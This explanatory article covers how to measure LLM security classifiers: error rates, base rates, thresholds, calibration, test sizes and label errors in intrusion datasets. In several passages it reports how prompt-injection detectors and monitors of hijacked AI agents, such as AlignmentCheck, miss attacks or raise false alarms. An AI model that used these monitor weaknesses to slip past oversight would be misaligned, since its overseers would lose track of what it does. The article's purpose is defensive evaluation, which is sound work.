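# How reliable are language models as security classifiers? False alarms, missed attacks and untested ground truth

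## What an LLM security classifier does and how it can be wrong

A security classifier is a program that reads security data, such as a network log, an email or a file, and labels it as part of an attack or as harmless. Organisations have used such programs for decades. Early ones used lists of known attack patterns, and later ones used statistical models of normal activity. An LLM security classifier does the same job with a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and that can follow written instructions. It gives a verdict, usually "malicious" or "benign". Many of these verdicts concern alerts, which are warnings that automatic detectors send to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems. A person or program there then performs alert triage, which means deciding whether to close an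 alert or pass it on for investigation.

### One alert from start to finish

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a small working example of the whole process from alert to verdict. A detector watching a web server raises an alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour". The alert is invented, but the logs behind it come from a public dataset that contains a real sequence of attack steps. A fixed query counts the recent events and lists the busiest network addresses. Given the alert and this overview, a language model selects further queries from a short menu and keywords for a text search of the login records. The search finds 286 failed logins, all for one user and from one address. A second call to the model summarises the findings. A third call uses the summary to produce a verdict of malicious with confidence 0.9, along with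 advice to reset the user's password at once and require a second login factor.

If the verdict had been "benign", the alert would have closed. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attacker whose alert closes can carry on. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time. In the paper's example, a mail account had seven successful logins in three minutes from a single address inside the company network. The model proposed "attack" with a confidence of 0.95, on the ground that the logins were too close together for a person at a keyboard. The alert was harmless, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting produces the same pattern. In this system, a separate model call challenged the proposal and another reversed it. The model wrote the 0.95 itself, and nobody had measured how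 often it is right when it gives that figure.

### Three forms of classifier

The simplest form is a general model given a prompt containing written instructions and the alert, email or log extract. It returns a verdict, often with a confidence figure and a short explanation. It needs no special training, but its only evidence about the case is what someone pastes into the prompt. Eilertsen and colleagues tried this as a comparison, giving four models the alert and the overview without letting them search. In 100 runs per model on the attack logs, none of the four answered "malicious". Two answered "uncertain" almost every time, one answered "benign" every time, and the fourth gave a mix of both answers.

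An agent is a language model that can call tools and use the results to choose its next step. It receives an alert and access to the organisation's logs, and returns a verdict with a justification and a record of its searches. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, the agent has four search operations and a lookup for identifying machines, and it must decide what to fetch and when it has enough. In the more tightly scripted workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues, the same four models reached the correct verdict in 81 to 100 percent of runs on the attack logs. All of those runs repeat a single attack, so they are better evidence of consistency than of how well the models handle different attacks. Unlike a prompted model, an agent can also fail by searching for the wrong thing, finding nothing, and treating the empty result as a sign that nothing happened.

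The third form is a small model fine-tuned for one task, which means that an existing model is trained further on examples of that task, here pieces of security data paired with the correct verdicts. It takes in one text and outputs a label or a score, usually with no explanation. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) illustrates how much fine-tuning can improve detection of prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. Before fine-tuning, the small model caught 11.6 percent of the attacks because it labelled nearly everything safe. After fine-tuning, it caught 99.4 percent and flagged 2.6 percent of the harmless inputs. Prompt injection can also target the classifiers themselves, since all three forms read text that an attacker may have written.

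Designers can combine the forms. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (Somani and Cherukuri, 2025) describes an intrusion detector in which a small fine-tuned model produces the verdict and a general model generates a written explanation of it.

Models described as small range from Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to models with 20 billion or more. An organisation can run them on its own machines, which is often the deciding factor when its data is confidential. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) give privacy, compliance, rules about where data may be stored, and the cost of processing huge volumes of logs with a large model as reasons to use small ones. They work for IBM and built the models they recommend, but researchers on other projects reason the same way. *Security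 Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a tool that looks for confidential material in documents. Sending each document to a cloud service would create the exposure the tool is meant to prevent, so its developers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model to run locally. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) deals with government papers that officials have not yet cleared for release. It calls processing them through an outside cloud provider "often legally or politically untenable", so the study included a 9-billion-parameter model that runs on consumer hardware with no network connection.

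### Four outcomes and the figures computed from them

Any classifier that must answer "attack" or "harmless" can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose it is given 1,000 cases, 200 of them attacks.

| | Classifier flags the case | Classifier passes the case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Harmless | 120 (false positives) | 680 (true negatives) | 800 |
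| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a harmless case that the classifier calls an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it calls harmless. Four figures follow from the table:

- Recall, the share of real attacks that the classifier flags, is 180 / 200 = 90 percent. Other names for it are sensitivity and true positive rate.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, is 120 / 800 = 15 percent. One minus this, 85 percent, is the specificity.
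- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, is 180 / 300 = 60 percent.
- The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 72 percent.

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table. Precision combines the rows, so it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks. The base rate is 20 percent here but usually far lower in a working security centre, which lowers precision even if the classifier has not changed.

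F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the test set, which makes it an awkward headline number. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested several detectors on a set in which 66 percent of the prompts were attacks, and compared them with a rule that flags everything. The rule has perfect recall, a precision of 66 percent and an F1 score of 79.5 percent. The study's own fine-tuned classifier scored lower, at 77.9 percent. A published competitor also had perfect recall, but it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. On the 1,000 invented cases above, the flag-everything rule would have an F1 score of only 33 percent, so F1 scores from test sets with different shares of attacks are not comparable.

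Tsegai and colleagues add a measure that matters for closing alerts automatically, the share of closed alerts that really are harmless. In the table it is 680 / 700, or 97 percent, even though the classifier missed one attack in ten. The share is high partly because most of the alerts are harmless, so closing all 1,000 unread would still score 80 percent.

Some systems can also answer "uncertain", which doesn't fit in a two-column table. One of the models that Eilertsen and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, answered "malicious" in all 100 runs on the attack logs and "uncertain" in all 100 on the harmless ones. If only "malicious" counts as a flag, the model made no errors. If "uncertain" alerts also go to an analyst, the analyst receives every alert, and the model's answers help only in deciding which to read first.

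### Moving the threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, and the organisation picks a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. Raising it cuts false alarms and lets more attacks through; lowering it does the reverse. The same invented classifier might behave like this:

| Threshold | Attacks missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
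| 0.3 | 4 | 320 | 98% | 40% | 38% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 120 | 90% | 15% | 60% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 8 | 60% | 1% | 94% | 73% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples the missed attacks but barely changes F1. Which row is best depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, which F1 does not take into account.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, described these curves for an earlier generation of detectors and warned testers to measure both rates with the same configuration. Otherwise, a vendor could quote the recall from the top row of the table and the false positive rate from the bottom row.

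A classifier's default threshold can cause many false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The probes screened the outputs of software tools and passed anything suspicious to a second check. Per million outputs, of which 10,000 were attacks, a standard probe at the default threshold of 0.5 sent a median of 315,000 to the second check, and at least 305,000 of those were harmless. A stricter threshold, set so that the probe flags 1 percent of normal outputs in the applications used for training, still stopped a median of 79 percent of successful attacks. A probe with better training data stopped 95 percent with about the same number of second checks. Changing the threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks, and better training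 can improve that trade-off.

A prompted model that answers in words has no adjustable threshold, or only a very coarse one. Changing the prompt's wording can also shift the balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but less predictably. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave a general model four different prompts for the same task, spotting instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The lowest detection rate was 11 percent, with 1.4 percent of harmless inputs flagged, and the highest was 93 percent, with 18.9 percent flagged. A single accuracy figure for the model would describe its performance with only one of those prompts.

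### Ground truth

Calculating any of the numbers so far requires knowing which cases were attacks. Ground truth is the correct verdict for each test case, established independently of the classifier under test. In practice, people or programs label the cases, and they make mistakes. Ground truth is tested, rather than merely accepted by a researcher, when the labels do not come from the classifier or anything that shares its errors, someone has checked them for mistakes, and the cases resemble the traffic that the classifier will meet.

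The benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues is careful but limited. Its labels are independent of the agents being tested, because they come from annotations of a recorded attack and the agents cannot see those annotations. The labels were only partly checked, however. An alert that matches no annotated attack event counts as benign, so any gap in the annotations becomes a wrong label. The researchers looked for attack alerts whose log line also appears under the benign label, ignoring the time and process number, and found three among 225. The benchmark is weakest in its resemblance to real traffic, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from two kinds of web-server scanning and 433 of the 1,022 benign alerts are successful mail logins. A good score is evidence that an agent can detect scanning, but little evidence that it can detect stolen passwords or a dishonest employee.

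Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. NIST wrote in its 2003 bulletin that there is "no such thing as a standard network" and that both normal and attack traffic change over time. Distribution shift can sharply affect fine-tuned models. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* detected every attack in two categories represented in its training data, but only 18.2 percent of attacks in a category that relied on disguised text.

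Testing on an organisation's own traffic would deal with the shift, but the labels would be less reliable. NIST noted that real background data may contain attacks that nobody knows about. Staged attacks have reliable labels, but their surroundings are artificial.

### Why missed attacks are harder to see

When a classifier raises a false alarm, a person can investigate it and record that it was false. A missed attack produces a closed alert or no alert, so nobody has a reason to investigate. An organisation that checks only what its classifier flags can therefore estimate precision from its daily work but not recall, a distortion that statisticians call verification bias.

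Records of false alarms can also be wrong. Attackers planted malicious code in the desktop app of 3CX, a maker of communications software. Security products began flagging the app on 22 March 2023, and customers asked about it on the company's forum that day, a week before the public disclosure on 29 March, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*. Users and the company's support staff seem to have assumed the alerts were false positives. A security executive quoted in CRN's *3CX Attack Shows The Dangers Of ‘Alert Fatigue’ For Cybersecurity* suggested that many earlier false alarms had taught them to assume this. No language model was involved, but anyone who later used these people's judgements as labels would have marked correct detections as errors.

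Missed attacks tend to be discovered late, and often by someone other than the victim. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that the Google-owned firm investigated in 2025. The victim organisation found the first evidence itself in 52 percent of cases, an outside party notified it in 34 percent, and the attacker did so in 14 percent. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, or 122 days for espionage. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found. Intrusions involving one stealthy malware family went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time such an attack is found, the data that a classifier judged harmless may no longer exist.

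## What error rates imply when attacks are rare

When harmless events far outnumber attacks, a classifier can have high recall and a low false positive rate and still raise mostly false alerts. If a network logs a million events a day and 100 of them belong to attacks, a classifier with 99 percent recall flags 99 of the 100. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. An analyst who opens one of these 10,098 alerts has slightly less than a 1 in 100 chance of finding an attack.

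### Axelsson's argument

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how common the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that searches logs and network traffic for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the 1 percent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber all the sick people.

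Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the general formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

For the network above, this is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.98 percent. Changing the two error rates has very different effects:

| Recall | False positive rate | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
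|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

Perfect recall barely helps. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent, makes half of the alerts real.

Axelsson's scenario is a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day leave ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even with perfect recall, the false positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two alerts in three to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent are real. If the detector judges records in groups of ten, a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces only about 100 false alarms a day, but Axelsson expected even that many to make the person receiving them stop caring. No experiment had tested this in computer security at the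 time, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a later experiment. People trained on alarms that were 52 percent real went on to catch more threats, with fewer false alarms, than people trained on alarms that were 12 percent real.

Axelsson acknowledged that the number of break-ins was an assumption. If there were ten times as many break-ins, a false positive rate ten times higher would give about the same precision.

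In an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) doubted that even detectors with fixed rules could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the attacks. The 2000 article compared this target with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, but three came close, including the best entrant in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation understated false alarms, because the testers had introduced new attacks but kept the harmless traffic much the same.

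### From false positives to staff numbers

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), by Erbacher of the US Army Research Laboratory, returned to the argument two decades later. It found that most published machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

The review estimates how many analysts one such detector would require. The detector wrongly flags 0.37 percent of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. A campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011 would have handled about 120 million packets an hour, so the detector would have raised about 442,700 false alerts an hour. If an analyst can clear 12 alerts an hour, the network would need about 36,900 analysts on duty at any time, or 147,600 across four shifts. For comparison, Erbacher cites a survey in which 37 percent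 of security executives reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour.

The staffing figure is an extreme case, because one harmless connection can consist of thousands of packets and software can merge the alerts they cause. Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when a detector judges whole sessions instead of packets, and calls for research into removing duplicate alerts. A language model that reads one alert or one email at a time also makes far fewer decisions than a packet detector. Still, the calculation shows why a false positive rate means little without the number of decisions per day.

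Erbacher found that "false alarm rate" can mean the share of harmless cases flagged, the share of alerts that are false, or the share of attacks missed, depending on the paper. For the classifier in the first row of the table, these definitions give 1 percent, 99 percent and 1 percent, respectively. One published survey compared detectors using figures based on different definitions.

### Test sets with the wrong mix

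Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents acting on an attacker's instructions. In test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share.

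The researchers then recalculated the precision of several detectors, assuming that attackers had hijacked 2 percent of sessions. One detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, which means that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 88 percent of the time. At its chosen threshold, only 7.6 percent of its alerts would be real attacks. The area under the curve does not reflect this low precision because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

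AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, had similar difficulties. It asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user never set. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90 percent of the hijacked sessions in one benchmark and 17.3 percent of the harmless ones. At a 2 percent attack rate, fewer than one alert in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a better model, the false positive rate fell to 3.8 percent and precision rose to 32 percent. The change of model didn't help on a second benchmark, where AlignmentCheck with Sonnet flagged 31.3 percent of harmless sessions and precision was 5.4 percent.

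Precision falls quickly as attacks become rarer. A fine-tuned detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, has 89 percent precision when 1 input in 10 is an attack but 7 percent when 1 in 1,000 is. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence that wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless interactions has about 48 percent precision when 1 percent of interactions are attacks. To keep that precision when 0.1 percent are attacks, it has to cut its false alarm rate to 0.1 percent. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since the true one is rarely known.

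Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less informative. A classifier with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate is 99 percent accurate on any mix of cases. On the million-event network, a program that never flags anything is more accurate, at 99.99 percent. Erbacher argues for dropping accuracy as a measure because passing a harmless packet raises it as much as catching an attack does.

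With F1, the flag-everything rule does best when nearly all the cases are attacks. One jailbreak test set, used by Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, is 97 percent malicious. On such a set the rule has an F1 score of 2 × 0.97 / 1.97 = 0.985. The table compares it with the 99-percent-accurate classifier on different mixes:

| Share of attacks | Classifier's precision | Classifier's F1 | F1 from flagging everything | Accuracy from flagging nothing |
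|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.97% | 0.995 | 0.985 | 3% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.990 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.664 | 0.020 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.019 | 0.0002 | 99.99% |

In the first row, an excellent classifier and a useless one differ by a hundredth of a point. In the last row, the excellent classifier appears to have failed. Recall and the false positive rate are the same in every row, so readers can calculate precision for their own base rate if a study reports both. This calculation assumes that the study's attacks and harmless cases resemble the reader's.

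### Setting a threshold from the costs of error

Precision shows how much of an analyst's effort goes to waste, but whether the waste is acceptable depends on what a missed attack costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. Correct decisions cost nothing extra. Flagging the alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the alert is harmless. Closing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

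(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses this rule with a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed attack, which gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1 percent. If an alert has a 20 percent chance of being an attack, the expected loss is 0.8 for flagging it and 2 for closing it, so it goes to an analyst. At 5 percent, the expected losses are 0.95 and 0.5, so the alert is closed. The default threshold of 50 percent is right only if both errors have the same loss.

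At the same costs, the classifier with a 1 percent false positive rate is worse than no classifier on the million-event network. It causes 9,999 false alarms and misses one attack event, for a total cost of 10,009. Switching it off means missing all 100 attack events, which costs 1,000. The classifier lowers the total cost only if a miss costs more than 101 times as much as a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, the total falls to 110, well below the cost of switching the classifier off.

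The 10 to 1 ratio is an illustration, and real ratios could be far higher. Erbacher puts the average cost of a successful attack at $3.92 million. If checking an alert costs $5 of an analyst's time, the rule would flag anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being such an attack, which would produce more alerts than any team could check. The rule also assumes that each false alarm has a fixed cost, but in a busy team every extra false alarm also delays the investigation of real attacks.

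Some benchmarks instead weight the two kinds of error unequally in their scores. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, combines recall with the share of harmless alerts dismissed and gives recall nine times the weight. This score favours cautious agents but is a poor measure of performance when attacks are rare. For a classifier with 99 percent recall, cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises the score only from 0.990 to 0.991. On the million-event network, the same improvement raises precision from 1 percent to 50 percent.

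### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the cases it scores at 0.2 are attacks. Suppose a model gives 100 alerts a score of 0.05 and 20 of them are attacks. With costs of 10 for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm, the rule closes all 100 alerts at a cost of 200, when flagging them would have cost 80. Scores that are too high fill the queue with alerts that should have been closed.

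A change in the base rate can produce such errors even when a model was well calibrated in testing. If half of the test cases were attacks, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an event is an attack. On a network where 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 10,000, or a probability of 0.09 percent. This correction is simple if only the base rate has changed and both the old and new rates are known. It doesn't help when the model misclassifies unfamiliar attacks. Majhi and colleagues found that simple text classifiers confidently scored 72 percent of attacks from new sources as benign. The correction also doesn't apply to untested confidence figures that a language model writes itself, such as the 0.95 that Tsegai and colleagues describe.

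Chowdhury and Tanvir tested calibration combined with a cost-based threshold on two conventional classifiers, using a public set of network traffic. With uncalibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, one classifier missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. After calibration, with a threshold of 0.091 and an extra rule to escalate uncertain cases, it missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms. The researchers made all these changes together, so the result does not show how much calibration contributed. They also simulated the analysts' decisions. The test set contains tens of thousands of attacks, so extra flags are more likely to be worthwhile than they would be on a quiet network.

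### How many test cases a claim needs

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, lowering the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent raises precision from 9 to 50 percent, but small test sets cannot distinguish the two rates. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for r gives the rule of three: the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no false alarms is about 3/n. Supporting a rate of 0.01 percent therefore takes about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one. At Erbacher's figure of 12 alerts an hour, checking the labels of 30,000 cases by hand would take 2,500 hours.

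One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, and they report an upper limit of about 0.4 percent for its false positive rate. If 1 event in 10,000 were an attack, a rate near that limit would make about 98 percent of the detector's alerts false. The absence of false alarms in 825 sessions is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a network where attacks are rare.

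Estimating recall has the same problem, and attacks are harder to collect. A classifier that catches only 55 percent of attacks has a 5 percent chance of catching five out of five, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. Catching all five therefore shows only that recall is at least about 55 percent, at one-sided 95 percent confidence. Showing at least 90 percent recall takes 29 attacks without a miss, and 99 percent takes 299. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 299 attacks by sampling events at random would require labelling about 3 million events.

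Several tests of language models are this small. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 35 alerts, of which 5 were attacks. The model dismissed all 30 false alarms and caught 4 of the attacks, for an accuracy of 97.1 percent. By the same kind of calculation, its true false positive rate could be as high as 9.5 percent and its true recall as low as 34 percent.

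These limits also assume that each case is drawn independently from the traffic the classifier will handle. Testing on thirty thousand nearly identical mail logins measures performance only on mail logins. The 100 runs that Eilertsen and colleagues made on a single attack count as one case for estimating recall.

### Triage after other tools have filtered the events

Axelsson's figures are for a detector that reads raw logs. A language model doing triage usually reads alerts that other tools have already selected, and attacks are much more common among those. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Gharib and colleagues, 2024) describes incidents graded by analysts at Microsoft's customers. The analysts judged 19 percent to be real attacks, 35 percent false positives, and 46 percent "benign positives", a category that includes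 purely informational incidents. At a base rate of 19 percent, a classifier with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would have a precision of 96 percent, compared with 1 percent on the raw events.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports very different figures for network alerts at a US supercomputing centre. Of 14.4 million alerts over about 20 months, 1,114 were linked to successful attacks, or roughly 1 in 13,000, and nearly all of those came from a single break-in. Another 27 percent of the alerts involved failed attempts. The base rate is therefore about 0.01 percent if only successful attacks count, and at least 27 percent if attempts count too. The data come from one research network that is unusually open to outside users, but they show that filtering does not guarantee a high base rate and that the rate depends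 on what counts as an attack.

Filtering also makes the remaining harmless cases harder to classify, because the ones that get through look suspicious. Abbasi and colleagues found that a detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7 percent of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. For that detector, a filter that tripled the base rate but left only the difficult harmless cases would barely improve precision, because the false positive rate would also roughly triple. Tests on ordinary traffic therefore tend to underestimate a triage model's false positive rate.

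Attacks that the earlier tools miss never reach the model. In the supercomputing centre's records, network alerts missed 4 of 11 successful attacks, so even a perfect triage model reading those alerts would have found at most 7. Making the rules stricter could raise the base rate but miss more attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules, found that rules matching general signs of malicious behaviour create much more work for analysts, though they are meant to catch more attacks. It also found that better rule design could reduce the workload at one security centre without losing coverage.

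When attacks are common among the alerts, wrongly closing real alerts becomes the main danger. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) had a language model review 114 alerts that combined signals from several sources, 57 percent of which were real. The model closed about 90 percent of the false alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to around 3. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack, varying by run or configuration. So about a third or more of the alerts it closed were attacks. The alerts covered 53 percent of the attacks in the test before the model's review, and those left open afterwards covered 30 to 37 percent.

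## Audits of the labels that classifiers are tested against

Every error rate so far assumes that the labels in the test set are right. A test cannot reliably measure a false positive rate lower than the share of wrong labels. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the technology company Cisco detects attacks on language models. In their view, a labelling error rate higher than the desired false positive rate "would be unworkable".

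A short calculation shows why. Let e be the share of cases labelled harmless that are really attacks. A good classifier flags nearly all of these attacks, and each one enters the results as a false alarm:

measured false positive rate = (1 − e) × true false positive rate + e × recall

For two classifiers that both catch 99 percent of attacks, the results would be:

| Attacks among cases labelled harmless (e) | Measured rate if the true rate is 0.01% | Measured rate if the true rate is 0.1% |
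|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.09% |

In the last row, one classifier raises ten times as many false alarms as the other, but their measured rates are almost the same. About 99 percent of the better classifier's apparent false alarms are real attacks.

When attacks are rare, the opposite mistake, labeling harmless events as attacks, can distort the results more. On the network with a million events a day and 100 attack events, suppose that 0.1 percent of the harmless events are labeled as attacks. There would then be about 1,000 false attacks in addition to the 100 real ones. A classifier that catches 99 of the real attacks and marks nearly everything else as harmless would have a measured recall of 9 percent.

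These calculations assume that errors in the labels are independent of the classifier's errors. If the same errors appear in both, the test counts them as correct answers, and the classifier looks better than it is.

### Five sources of labels

Testers usually get their labels in one of five ways, each with a characteristic error.

| Source of the label | Characteristic error | Usual effect on a good classifier's score |
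|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks | Everything the attacking machine does counts as an attack, even if it fails or does nothing | Recall looks too low |
| Matching alerts to a record of known attacks | Attacks missing from the record count as harmless | False positive rate looks too high |
| Analysts' closing decisions | Alerts closed out of habit or haste count as harmless | False positive rate looks too high |
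| An older dataset | Old mistakes and unsuitable definitions carry over | Either rate can move in either direction |
| Another language model | The labelling model and the classifier make similar mistakes | Both rates look too good |

Matching is safest with a recording of a staged attack, as in the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues. On a working network, the record contains only the attacks that somebody found, so a classifier that detects an attack nobody had found is marked wrong.

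Analysts make plenty of decisions, but they make them to clear a queue, not to create test data. Their categories can also be a poor fit for a test that needs two labels, because the tester has to decide what to do with cases such as the "benign positives" in Microsoft's data.

### Corrections to a standard network dataset

CIC-IDS2017 is a public dataset of traffic from a test network where the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity staged attacks over five days. It contains about 2.8 million flows, each a statistical summary of one connection between two machines. Its creators labelled the flows by address and time alone, so any flow between an attacking machine and its victim during an attack counted as part of the attack.

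For *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen rebuilt the flows from the raw traffic and found that 25.9 percent of the original flows were leftovers from other connections. The software that built the original flows treated a connection as closed once one side had signalled that it was finished, although both sides must do so. The last few packets then became a separate flow with the same label as the first.

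Other attack flows contained no data from the attacker. Machines infected with botnet software, which lets an attacker control them remotely, tried to contact their controller. Two-thirds of these attempts were rejected but still counted as botnet traffic. The largest group of attack flows came from an outdated tool that was supposed to keep a web server's connections open but asked the server to close them.

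Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows, marked the empty ones as "attempted" attacks, and counted those as benign in their tests. They then trained and tested a random forest, a conventional classifier made of many decision trees, on both the original and the corrected data:

| Type of attack | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
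| Brute-force attack on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Denial of service with the outdated tool | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the original flows were labelled botnet, so even a large change in botnet detection barely affects overall accuracy. With the original labels, the classifier had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. Researchers had taken high accuracy as a sign that the data was sound, which helped to hide the errors.

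The correction involves a judgement about what counts as an attack. A failed attempt to reach a botnet's controller transfers nothing malicious, but it is good evidence that the machine is infected. Engelen and colleagues defend the new label for detectors that judge each flow in isolation. The same event might need the opposite label when a language model is given the alert together with the machine's other activity.

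Later audits found more errors. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported many undocumented errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, including errors in how the creators had carried out the attacks. They published a rebuilt dataset and the rules that assign its labels. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes duplicated packets and attacks that lacked a correct label. When an attack is labelled as harmless, a detector's correct alert is counted as a false alarm, which was not the problem with the empty botnet flows.

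The dataset is still widely used. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, calls it one of the most used benchmarks for network intrusion detection and uses the corrected release. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls the dataset "a top standard" and describes a version with 2.8 million flows, the size of the original.

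Studies that name the same dataset may test on different data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the mix of traffic in several studies of CIC-IDS2017 and found no two alike, because researchers had merged, thinned out or dropped classes. About 20 percent of the flows in the original dataset are labeled as attacks. In the test set for *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026), which trains a language model on this dataset, the share is 83.3 percent. The model catches 42 percent of attack flows and wrongly flags 5 percent of benign ones, which gives a precision of 97.7 percent on that mix. If only 20 percent of the flows were attacks, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 68 percent.

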